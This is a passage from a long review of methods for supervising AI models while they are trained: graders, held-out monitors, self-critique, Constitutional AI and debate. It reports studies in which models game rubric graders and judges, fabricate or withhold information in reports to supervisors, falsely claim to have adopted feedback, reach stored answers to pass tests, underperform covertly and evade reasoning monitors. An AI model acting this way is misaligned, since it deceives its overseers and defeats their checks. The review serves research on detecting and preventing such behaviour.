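| About 30% ignored | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% ignored | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Ignoring half the rubric slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Training with the full rubric and stopping at the best point would have given a science score of 67.5, ten points above the late score with half the rubric ignored. A developer who can occasionally check results with a better grader should therefore probably start with early stopping.

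At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues took the rubric items for which the worker had just begun to earn credit and measured what share of them the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical grader, this share grew from 39% to 65%, so by the end most of the new credit was undeserved. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit for half of a two-part requirement or accepting a claim that the answer only implied. A grader that makes such mistakes might pass the shop's agent for opening the order record even if the agent never counted the days.

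Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a grader to see exactly when gaming began. The grader gave a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise in the answer. The worker learned to exploit the bias in six of eight set-ups, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good answers, because ordinary training then reinforced the feature along with the good answers.

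Training with the grader that rewarded self-praise also made the model worse at the real task. Its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training with the ordinary grader raised it to 47.4. Signs of gaming include a gap between two graders' scores and a phrase or format that becomes common in high-scoring answers without making them better. Wahi found that a judge's approval of an agent's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% when the agent adopted the judge's favourite terms, with no change in how well it found defects.

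These graders gave scores, but a supervisor that writes critiques is just as vulnerable to gaming if its approval becomes the reward. ECHO and Critique-GRPO avoid much of this risk by rewarding the worker for the task's result. MAPPA's agents are more vulnerable because they train on their coach's scores.

### Misreporting to the supervisor

A supervisor often depends on the worker's own account of what it did. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a worker reporting to a supervisor through 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up. The supervisor gave feedback and allowed up to three attempts at each task. Random events, such as data being withdrawn or investors threatening to leave, added pressure. A separate auditor, also a language model, later read the whole history and flagged any exchange in which the worker fabricated, withheld or obscured information.

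Across 11 models from 2024 and 2025, the average share of flagged exchanges ranged from 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.3% for DeepSeek V3-0324, with GPT-4o at 63.7%. Fabrication was the most common type of deception. In a closer test of two models, deception generally increased with pressure, although GPT-4o's rate fell at the highest level, where it tended to generate reminders to be honest.

Calling all of this deception may be too strong. A model that invents a survey result may be filling a gap, as language models often do, without meaning to mislead anyone. Either way, the supervisor approves work based on invented evidence. The researchers also didn't train the workers on the supervisor's feedback, so the rates describe how these models behave under supervision and don't show what they would learn from it.

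One case combined misreporting with unused feedback. The supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the round whenever it cited a document. Gemini replied that it had "internalized" the requirement but kept citing documents incorrectly. A supervisor that read only the reply would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

Contradictions between reports and unsupported claims of compliance are useful warnings. Auditing the whole history found 7.1% more cases than checking only the step after each event. Where possible, the supervisor should also compare the report with the record. If the shop's agent reports that it checked the delivery date, the supervisor can check the tool log to see whether it opened the order.

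### Covert underperformance

A worker can also do less than it can without reporting it. Suppose the shop asks its agent to sort 100 complaints for a product-safety review and 100 equally difficult ones for a sales report. It sorts 60 correctly for the review and 90 for the sales report, but reports that it did its best on both.

A supervisor that sees only the review can't easily tell low effort from low ability. The agent might be holding back effort because it has an unstated objection to the review, or because training taught it to try less hard at that kind of work.

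Reading the worker's reasoning might reveal the cause, but it isn't a complete safeguard. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that models of this class could, under adversarial conditions, evade monitors that read their written reasoning. The warning is based largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. Overall, Astra was less likely to break security and safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

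Comparing the shop's two jobs would help, because they are equally difficult and differ only in purpose. Developers can build similar pairs for any work where they suspect a problem. They can also accept refusals, so that a worker that objects to a task doesn't have to either do it or pretend to fail.

### How well the remedies work

A held-out grader, one that plays no part in the reward, is the most practical defence against gaming. It can be an expensive model, since it only needs to grade a sample of answers occasionally. It should come from a different model family because similar models tend to share mistakes, but even then it may be fooled. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which training against reasoning models produced answers that also fooled the held-out judge, winning 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test.

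Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a check that needs no second grader. They put the rubric in the worker's prompt, collected the answers it wrote, and measured how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. In every run, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, so it could indicate when to stop training. But it measures only how well the worker has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect a faulty rubric.

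Checks by execution, in which software runs the work or inspects its effects, are hard to pass through persuasion. In about fifty rounds of changes to agents' instructions, Wahi's automatic checks blocked or reversed 13, including one that had cut an agent's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. But the software can be faulty. In an early version, a change wiped out a judge's rubric, and the judge stopped giving ratings. The software filled in a 3 for each missing rating. These 3s happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's ratings had been, so the software accepted the change as an improvement, and only a human audit caught the error.

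Wahi also recommends planting a test case that no agent can pass honestly. Some agents had scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases because they could reach stored answers. One case was accidentally impossible, so passing it showed that they had used those answers. Without access to the answers, one of these agents scored 68.1%.

Human audits can catch faults that nobody thought to write an automated check for, but auditors miss some. If 5% of a worker's outputs are gamed, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Saunders and colleagues' raters found 27% of hidden flaws unaided and 45% with critiques. If auditors spot gamed outputs at the same rates, an audit of 60 outputs would expose the problem about 56% of the time unaided and 74% with critiques. Auditors will do better if they concentrate on outputs where two graders disagree than if they read at random.

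Retraining the supervisor on the worker's latest attempts keeps it up to date as the worker changes, and a second checker like the one in DeepSeekMath-V2 can catch faults the supervisor invents. The new training labels need to come from people, execution results or a better grader, because a supervisor that supplies its own labels will pass on its blind spots. If the supervisor is rewarded only for the worker's success, more training could make it leak more answers to the worker.

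The case for keeping at least one monitor out of the reward is strongest when the monitor reads the worker's reasoning, because training against it can teach the worker to hide misbehavior instead of stopping it. Developers who keep a monitor out give up a training signal, and they must also avoid using it indirectly. If they keep adjusting the training until the monitor stops flagging problems, they are selecting for workers that pass it, much as if it were in the reward. When it flags a problem, they should stop the run and look for the cause in the task, the guideline or the grader.

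## Letting the model criticise itself instead

A separate supervisor is one more model to run and keep up to date. A developer can avoid this by having the worker check its own work, which researchers call self-critique. The term covers several arrangements that behave differently.

Suppose the shop's agent has just offered a refund for the 43-day-old kettle. The developer could check the offer in three ways. The first is to ask the agent, in the same conversation, whether the offer was right. This critic has the same parameters as the worker and has the worker's reasoning in its context. The second is to open a new conversation with the same model, give it the order record, the returns rule and the offer, and instruct it to act as a critic. This critic has the worker's parameters but not its reasoning. The third is to send that material to another company's model, which has neither, though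 it probably learned from much of the same text. MAP's chief is a critic of the second kind, since it runs on the same base model as its workers and differs mainly in its instructions and documents.

The prompt can give the critic a distinct role. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) instructs the critic not to assume that the answer is right or wrong. The critic may report an error only if it can identify a specific factual mistake or fallacy, and it must not write a new answer.

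### The same conversation or a new one

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether the conversation affects a model's judgment by having ten models rate code patches and other actions, either in a new conversation or just after producing them. In one coding test, ratings from new conversations ranked a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the model was asked for the rating in a follow-up question, and to 89% when it wrote the patch and the rating in a single reply. Most of the change came from higher ratings for broken patches.

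Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference to its score, usually less than half a point out of ten. The bias appeared when the patch was part of the model's own earlier output. Giving one model more room to reason didn't reliably reduce the bias.

A developer could easily miss this problem, because testing a self-critic on a fixed set of examples can make it look better than it will be on its own work. When a model rated another model's patches, placed in the conversation as if they were its own, its accuracy stayed at 99%. The tests used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in long tasks is unknown, but starting a new conversation is an easy precaution.

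Letting a model criticise its own work may not help much with finding every fault in a document. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model review them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct, was 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original conversation did clearly worse, at 21.7%.

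### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe the first large use of self-critique to train a model against written principles. The researchers, at Anthropic, wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label harmful answers. The first stage has five steps:

1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to provoke harm. Asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
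2. The researchers ask it to criticise that answer under one of 16 written principles. It replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. They ask it to rewrite the answer, and it now advises against hacking.
4. They repeat the critique and rewrite until they have four revisions, choosing a principle at random each time.
5. They remove the critiques and fine-tune a pretrained model on the prompts and revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

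The first stage, in which the model criticises its own answers in the same conversation, uses 182,831 prompts, most of them written by a model. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model reads both alongside a principle and chooses the less harmful one, without writing any criticism. The researchers train a preference model (a network that predicts such choices) on these results and on human judgments of helpfulness, then use its scores for reinforcement learning.

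In comparisons, people rated the finished models less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm. With too much training, however, the models became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", a sign that they were exploiting the preference model.

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique first. The critique made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still generally an improvement. Much of the benefit seems to have come from asking for a safer answer. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

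Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and has revised it since. Other developers now widely follow the pattern of the second stage, for example in the rubric training for medical models. Critique-GRPO resembles the first stage because its worker also learns from revisions with the critique removed.

### Early failures without outside information

A model can fairly easily produce safer wording on request, but correcting a mistake in reasoning is harder because the model first has to notice it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and try again without outside information. The table shows the models' accuracy on school maths problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

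| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2, maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Some of the harm came from the wording of the request. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its maths accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original 91.5%, but no wording they tried improved accuracy.

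Earlier studies had reported large gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so a right answer could never become wrong. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the everyday questions. Guessing would have raised the score almost as much, to 87.9%, because each question has five options, and two different guesses among the four left after a wrong answer will include the right one half the time.

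Poor initial prompts also inflated the gains from self-correction. In a task that required the model to use specified words, one published method had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues rewrote the original instructions to make the requirement clear, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and similarly found no major study in which prompting alone had let a model correct itself on general tasks in a fair comparison. Models could usually use good feedback but had trouble producing it. Self-correction did work with reliable outside information, after large-scale fine-tuning, or when the answer, such as a list of politicians born in New York, could be split into parts that were easy to check.

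They count *Constitutional AI* among the unfair comparisons because nobody had told the model to avoid harm in its first answer. This is a good objection to treating the paper as proof of self-correction, but it matters less for the training method, which was meant to produce safer examples without human labels and did so.

These were models from 2023 and earlier, but newer ones can have the same problem. Kimi K3, for instance, did worse on research questions when it advised itself.

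### What training has changed

Models are better at correcting mistakes while they are still reasoning than these results suggest. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' partly written solutions. A range of open models often recovered, including some without special training for long reasoning.

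A model may correct an error without showing the correction in its written reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), R1 reasoning models with an error planted in their reasoning openly corrected it in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55% to 78% of cases, they left the error uncorrected in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer. A supervisor that judged the written reasoning would object to many correct answers.

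Training can strengthen self-critique, but the type of training matters. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning on planted mistakes did not teach models to correct themselves, even when these included many mistakes that a model might plausibly make. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training models to check their own solutions made them much better at it, and that they could then check other models' solutions too. Training them only to produce solutions barely improved their checking.

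Learning to criticise solutions can also make a model better at producing them. *Critique-Coder* (2025) combined ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems with practice at judging solutions. Its 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points above a model that had only the ordinary training. Training only on judging gave worse results than ordinary training, so it works best as a supplement.

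### ICRL: one model as worker and critic

*ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model both to do the task and to criticise failed attempts, using a different prompt for each role. If an attempt fails, the model writes a critique and tries again with the critique in its prompt. The critique earns a reward of 1 if the new attempt succeeds, and otherwise earns the change in score. *ICRL* calculates group-relative advantages separately for the two roles, because a reward of 1 for a critique isn't comparable with a reward of 1 for an attempt.

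For training, ICRL then removes the critique from the prompt and corrects for its absence with importance weighting, which divides a token's probability without the critique by its probability with it. To keep training stable, ICRL computes a separate weight for each token and caps large weights.

ICRL therefore learns least from the words that the critique made much more likely. Critique-GRPO does nearly the opposite, giving extra weight to words the worker would rarely have produced alone. The table compares the two with plain GRPO. All scores are averages for workers tested without critiques. During training, the critiques for Critique-GRPO came from the model itself.

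| Worker and tasks | GRPO | Critique-GRPO | ICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, agent tasks | 49.2 | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, agent tasks | 52.8 | 56.6 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 68.3 | 73.3 | 75.3 |

ICRL beats GRPO by 5.0 to 7.8 points, but it beats Critique-GRPO by only 1.1 to 2.0. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from learning from self-critique rather than from the choice of weights. Removing the weights from ICRL lowered its average from 69.8 to 67.8.

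Lin and colleagues also kept the trained 8-billion-parameter worker and gave it different critics:

| Critic | Household tasks | WebShop | Average critique length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 76.0% | – |
| The worker itself | 95.0% | 78.5% | 57 and 94 |
| OSS-20B | 95.0% | 79.0% | 922 and 975 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.5% | 80.0% | 527 and 418 |

The worker's own critiques were about as useful as those of much larger models, and far shorter. But only the worker had been trained to write critiques, so the comparison shows that training can make up for size, not that sharing parameters is better than training a separate critic of the same size.

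ICRL's procedure also criticises only failed attempts, so it needs an official result to identify them. If the researchers followed the same rule in this test, the critic could not have turned a right answer into a wrong one. The same advantage inflated the results of early studies of self-correction, and a shop's agent wouldn't have it with a live customer.

### Whether a second model makes different mistakes

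The main argument for a separate supervisor is that it should make different errors from the worker. Suppose a worker makes 100 errors and its supervisor misses 20% of them at random, so 20 go undetected. If the supervisor shares the misunderstanding behind half of the errors, it misses those 50 and 20% of the other 50, so 60 go undetected.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure has to allow for that. Its basic form is

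$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree by chance. Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. If the observed figure is 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. The researchers' version also uses the probabilities the models give to each option, and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

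One study found that model judges favour models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Using a different model as the judge therefore doesn't guarantee an independent judgement.

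Similarity also affects training. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' labels, the larger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. This result is a correlation and comes from labels rather than critiques, but it suggests that a worker learns more from a supervisor that knows different things.

Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend, and more overlap between models that share a developer or base model. According to Song's summary of that work, when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four answer options, independent errors would match about a third of the time.

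The overlap may extend beyond multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The gap between the models and humans is harder to explain that way, although the human figure comes from different research.

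A different model can still catch problems that the worker's own model misses. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), only two of the critics were better at judging their own reasoning than other models', and some of the strongest were noticeably worse at judging their own. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), a model and an outside auditor both found the main fault in a set of computer tasks, but only the auditor noticed that the instructions described a file as being on the desktop while the set-up script put it in another folder.

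Song measured the benefit by combining reviews of documents that Claude had written and that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude, each in a new conversation, together found 64 of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85. Both models found 35 of the same errors, compared with about 24 expected if their findings had been independent, so they tended to miss the same errors, but not always.

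GPT-5.4's ability may explain the extra errors found as much as its being a different model does, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker outside model, had a lower F1 score than Claude reviewing its own work in a new conversation. The study is also small, and its automatic scoring compared reports with Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have penalised Claude because many of its reviews were in English.

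### When self-critique is the better choice

A second model is worth adding when mistakes are serious, nothing else can check the work, and the second model is capable and measurably different from the first. Otherwise, self-critique in a new conversation often makes more sense, because the developer has only one model to train and store. With ICRL, the added critiques are also short.

Using one model as both worker and supervisor also reduces the mismatch between them. The critic improves as the worker does, provided that training covers both roles. In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues train both roles on the model's current output to keep them matched.

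Self-critique works best on tasks with an outside check. If software runs the worker's code and returns an error message, the model only has to interpret evidence that doesn't depend on its own judgment. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that self-correction works under these conditions. If software checked the date in the same way, the shop's agent could correct its own offer, and a second model that only reread the conversation would probably add little.

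## Using two opposed models and a judge instead

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards each model for winning. One model can therefore defend a correct answer when the other objects to it, whereas usually no other model argues against a supervisor's mistaken objection. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to train models on questions that people can't judge unaided.

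### How a debate works

Each model sees the question and gives an answer. The two then take turns making short statements, and the judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which gave more useful true information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser by the same amount. Afterward, the developer can use a trained model's answers without the debate.

Irving and colleagues give an example in which two models, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time. If both models always make their strongest point, the judge can rely on this one line of argument instead of examining all the others they could have had.

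A debate can also settle a question that would take the judge too long to work through. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and so on. After about 20 splits, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

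This method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would mean that honest answers win more often and training favours them. If the judge is easier to fool than to inform, training produces models that are good at fooling it.

In a debate, a model earns reward for exposing a fault that its opponent invented in a sound diagnosis. A lone supervisor has no opponent, so its false criticism stands unless something else tests it, such as software that runs the work or a second checker like the one in DeepSeekMath-V2. Debate only has this advantage if the rules allow a reply and the judge can tell which side is right.

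### Flaws hidden in long arguments

The main objection to debate is that a dishonest model can make an argument whose flaw its opponent can't find. Suppose one model, Alice, supports a false conclusion with 100 steps. One step is false, but they are all so hard to check that neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob may be sure the conclusion is wrong, but he has to challenge a particular step, and he has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) says the problem appeared without prompting in earlier experiments.

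In their solution, Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into steps, but Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each step is true. Alice then picks a step to debate further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she can't find a probability that is clearly wrong, Bob wins.

Bob therefore no longer has to find the flaw. He can give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true, and if the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. Alice doesn't know which step is false either, so she has no reliable way to find a step where Bob's estimate is badly wrong.

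But Bob can defeat some sound arguments in the same way. An honest argument with 100 necessary steps looks doubtful if each step is slightly uncertain. The honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion still holds if the probabilities change slightly, a condition called stability. A programmer could meet this condition by writing many overlapping tests, so that doubt about one doesn't undermine the rest.

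Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation. The method rejects a true claim if nobody can find a stable argument for it. Three of the current co-authors found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version's main theorem.

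The proof doesn't show that ordinary training will produce models that play this well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover with GRPO and trained an estimator to give accurate probabilities, both on questions about long passages. With 1-billion-parameter models, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover barely changed. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear improvement either.

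Guan and Hou call the failure structural, but the models may have been too small. The prover's steps often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The experiment also couldn't test the method's defence against deliberately hidden flaws, because training failed even without them.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even honest debaters may disclose information in the transcript that they should have kept private, which would matter in a hospital.

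### Debate against a single adviser

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recounts that in early experiments, one- or two-turn debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Later researchers mostly compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question the adviser.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories, typically 7,000 tokens long. The judge couldn't read the story, only the arguments and any quotations, which software checked against the text. The researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. They gave the adviser as many words as the two debaters combined. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer from two options.

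| Help for the judge | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive advisers. Supporters of debate would hope for this result, because training makes models more persuasive. But the adviser was a weak baseline, because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer half the time. Much of debate's benefit also came from telling the judge what was in the story, since a model judge that could read the story got 92.5% right.

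Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested nine tasks with 128 questions each. The tasks included maths and logic problems in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat the adviser, but on these problems it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

When the stronger model argued alone for the answer it would have chosen itself, it convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, the judge caught many more wrong answers but accepted slightly fewer right ones. On the text problems without a hidden article, the stronger model chose correctly 84% of the time, so a one-point drop in the judge's accuracy on right answers cancels a gain of about five points on wrong ones.

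Carro, Mester and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known technologies. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with one adviser.

The debate figures are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly at first and 53 afterward. Guessing would score 50%, so part of the rise could come from people giving up mistaken beliefs without learning which side was right. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although that drop could be due to chance. The results for model judges matter more here because training needs far more verdicts than people can give.

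### Debate against one critique

For a developer who already has a supervisor, the useful comparison is between a full debate and a single critique. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose solutions to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A critic then agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker judge marked it right or wrong. Because this critic can agree, it is closer to a supervisor than to an opponent that has to object.

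The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over a lone adviser in three of five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first statement. In the three pairings that improved, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. A single independent critique, which takes less compute, therefore did about as well as a full debate.

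The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge without a critic did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge started summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

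To test whether extra computation explained the gain, Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second adviser on the programming problems. This didn't close the gap. But only one of the two pairings in the test had benefited from debate, and they didn't run the test on the puzzles.

The research group Arcadia Alignment ran a different control in 2026. It generated many solutions and critiques and selected the ones that did best with the judge, which roughly imitates the effect of training without training any models. Adding a critic generally led to more accurate solutions, but selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference. The group then gave the solver as many tokens for thinking as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on programming and visual puzzles, but extra thinking did better on formal proofs. This is an early result, since the main test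 had only 28 questions, but it gives developers a reason to try longer thinking before adding a critic.

### Training the debaters

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, but most of these experiments used untrained debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama3-8B to argue with itself about stories the judge couldn't read. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. Training a single adviser to be persuasive brought no such improvement.

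Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge arguments from two advisers side by side, with neither replying to the other. This closed most of the gap between debate and a single adviser. As in later work by Elasky and colleagues, hearing another view seems to have mattered more than rebuttals.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that argued against the solution. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

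Without a critic, the solver learned to game the judge by inserting comments that imitated the judge or a critic. It was doing this about 90% of the time by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the extra 2.1 points because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

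The critic also exploited the judge. Without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers capped them at 150 words or fewer. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for objecting, and late in training it rarely conceded. It often raised trivial ambiguities in the question.

In the main experiment, the solver couldn't reply to these objections. Allowing a reply kept the judge more accurate when the researchers weakened it, but preliminary tests with the normal judge showed no advantage. Replies seem most useful when the judge can't check the work itself. Kenton and colleagues also discuss parallel work by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

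Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that debates with frozen critics did no better than training without a critic, and concluded that the solver and critic must train together. Arcadia Alignment found that a prompted critic was enough on most questions. Both findings could be right, because Arcadia's selection method puts much less pressure on the critic and solver than long training does. Like a frozen supervisor, a frozen critic could become stale as the solver changes.

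Debate also made training slower. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Neither they nor Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with a worker that revises its answers after reading critiques, so these experiments can't show which method works better with the same amount of computation.

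### Discussion among agents, and voting

"Multi-agent debate" usually means something different from two opposed models and a judge. *ARLArena* (2026) describes a version in which an odd number of agents answer a question independently. If no answer has a majority, each agent reads the others' answers and reasoning and tries again, until most of them agree. The agents have no assigned sides, and no judge picks a winner.

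The natural comparison for discussion is a majority vote on the agents' first answers. In the earlier example of fresh attempts, a majority vote raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 80% to 89.6%. Three independent agents would gain as much from voting, so discussion has to beat 89.6% to improve on a vote.

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that it will. *Debate or Vote* (2025) treats each agent as updating its belief in response to the others' answers. If $p_t$ is an agent's belief in the correct answer after round $t$, then under the model's assumptions

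$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1} \mid p_t] = p_t$$

so on average discussion neither helps nor hurts. It can still make the agents more alike. If the three agents always end up with the same answer but are each still right 80% of the time, the group is right only 80% of the time. Voting at the start would have been better.

This result depends on the agents having no way to recognise who is right. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that discussion can help if agents give more weight to confident answers and more confident answers tend to be correct more often. Starting with more varied answers also helps, because at least one agent is then more likely to be right. Hu and colleagues found other conditions under which discussion beats a vote, according to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026).

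Huang and colleagues found that discussion did no better than a majority vote on reasoning tasks when both used the same number of answers, as Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024. A developer should therefore try voting first, and shouldn't take results from this kind of discussion as evidence for or against debate before a judge.

### One patient, three methods

In an invented example, a patient has a fever and a cough. The scan report describes pneumonia and, in its last line, a small nodule elsewhere in the lung. The worker diagnoses pneumonia and doesn't mention the nodule. The right answer is pneumonia, plus a follow-up scan for the nodule.

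If the supervisor points out the nodule that the worker left out, as MAP's chief did in a similar case, the worker adds the follow-up scan. But if the supervisor wrongly insists that the nodule explains the fever, the worker may drop the correct diagnosis of pneumonia, and no other model argues for keeping it.

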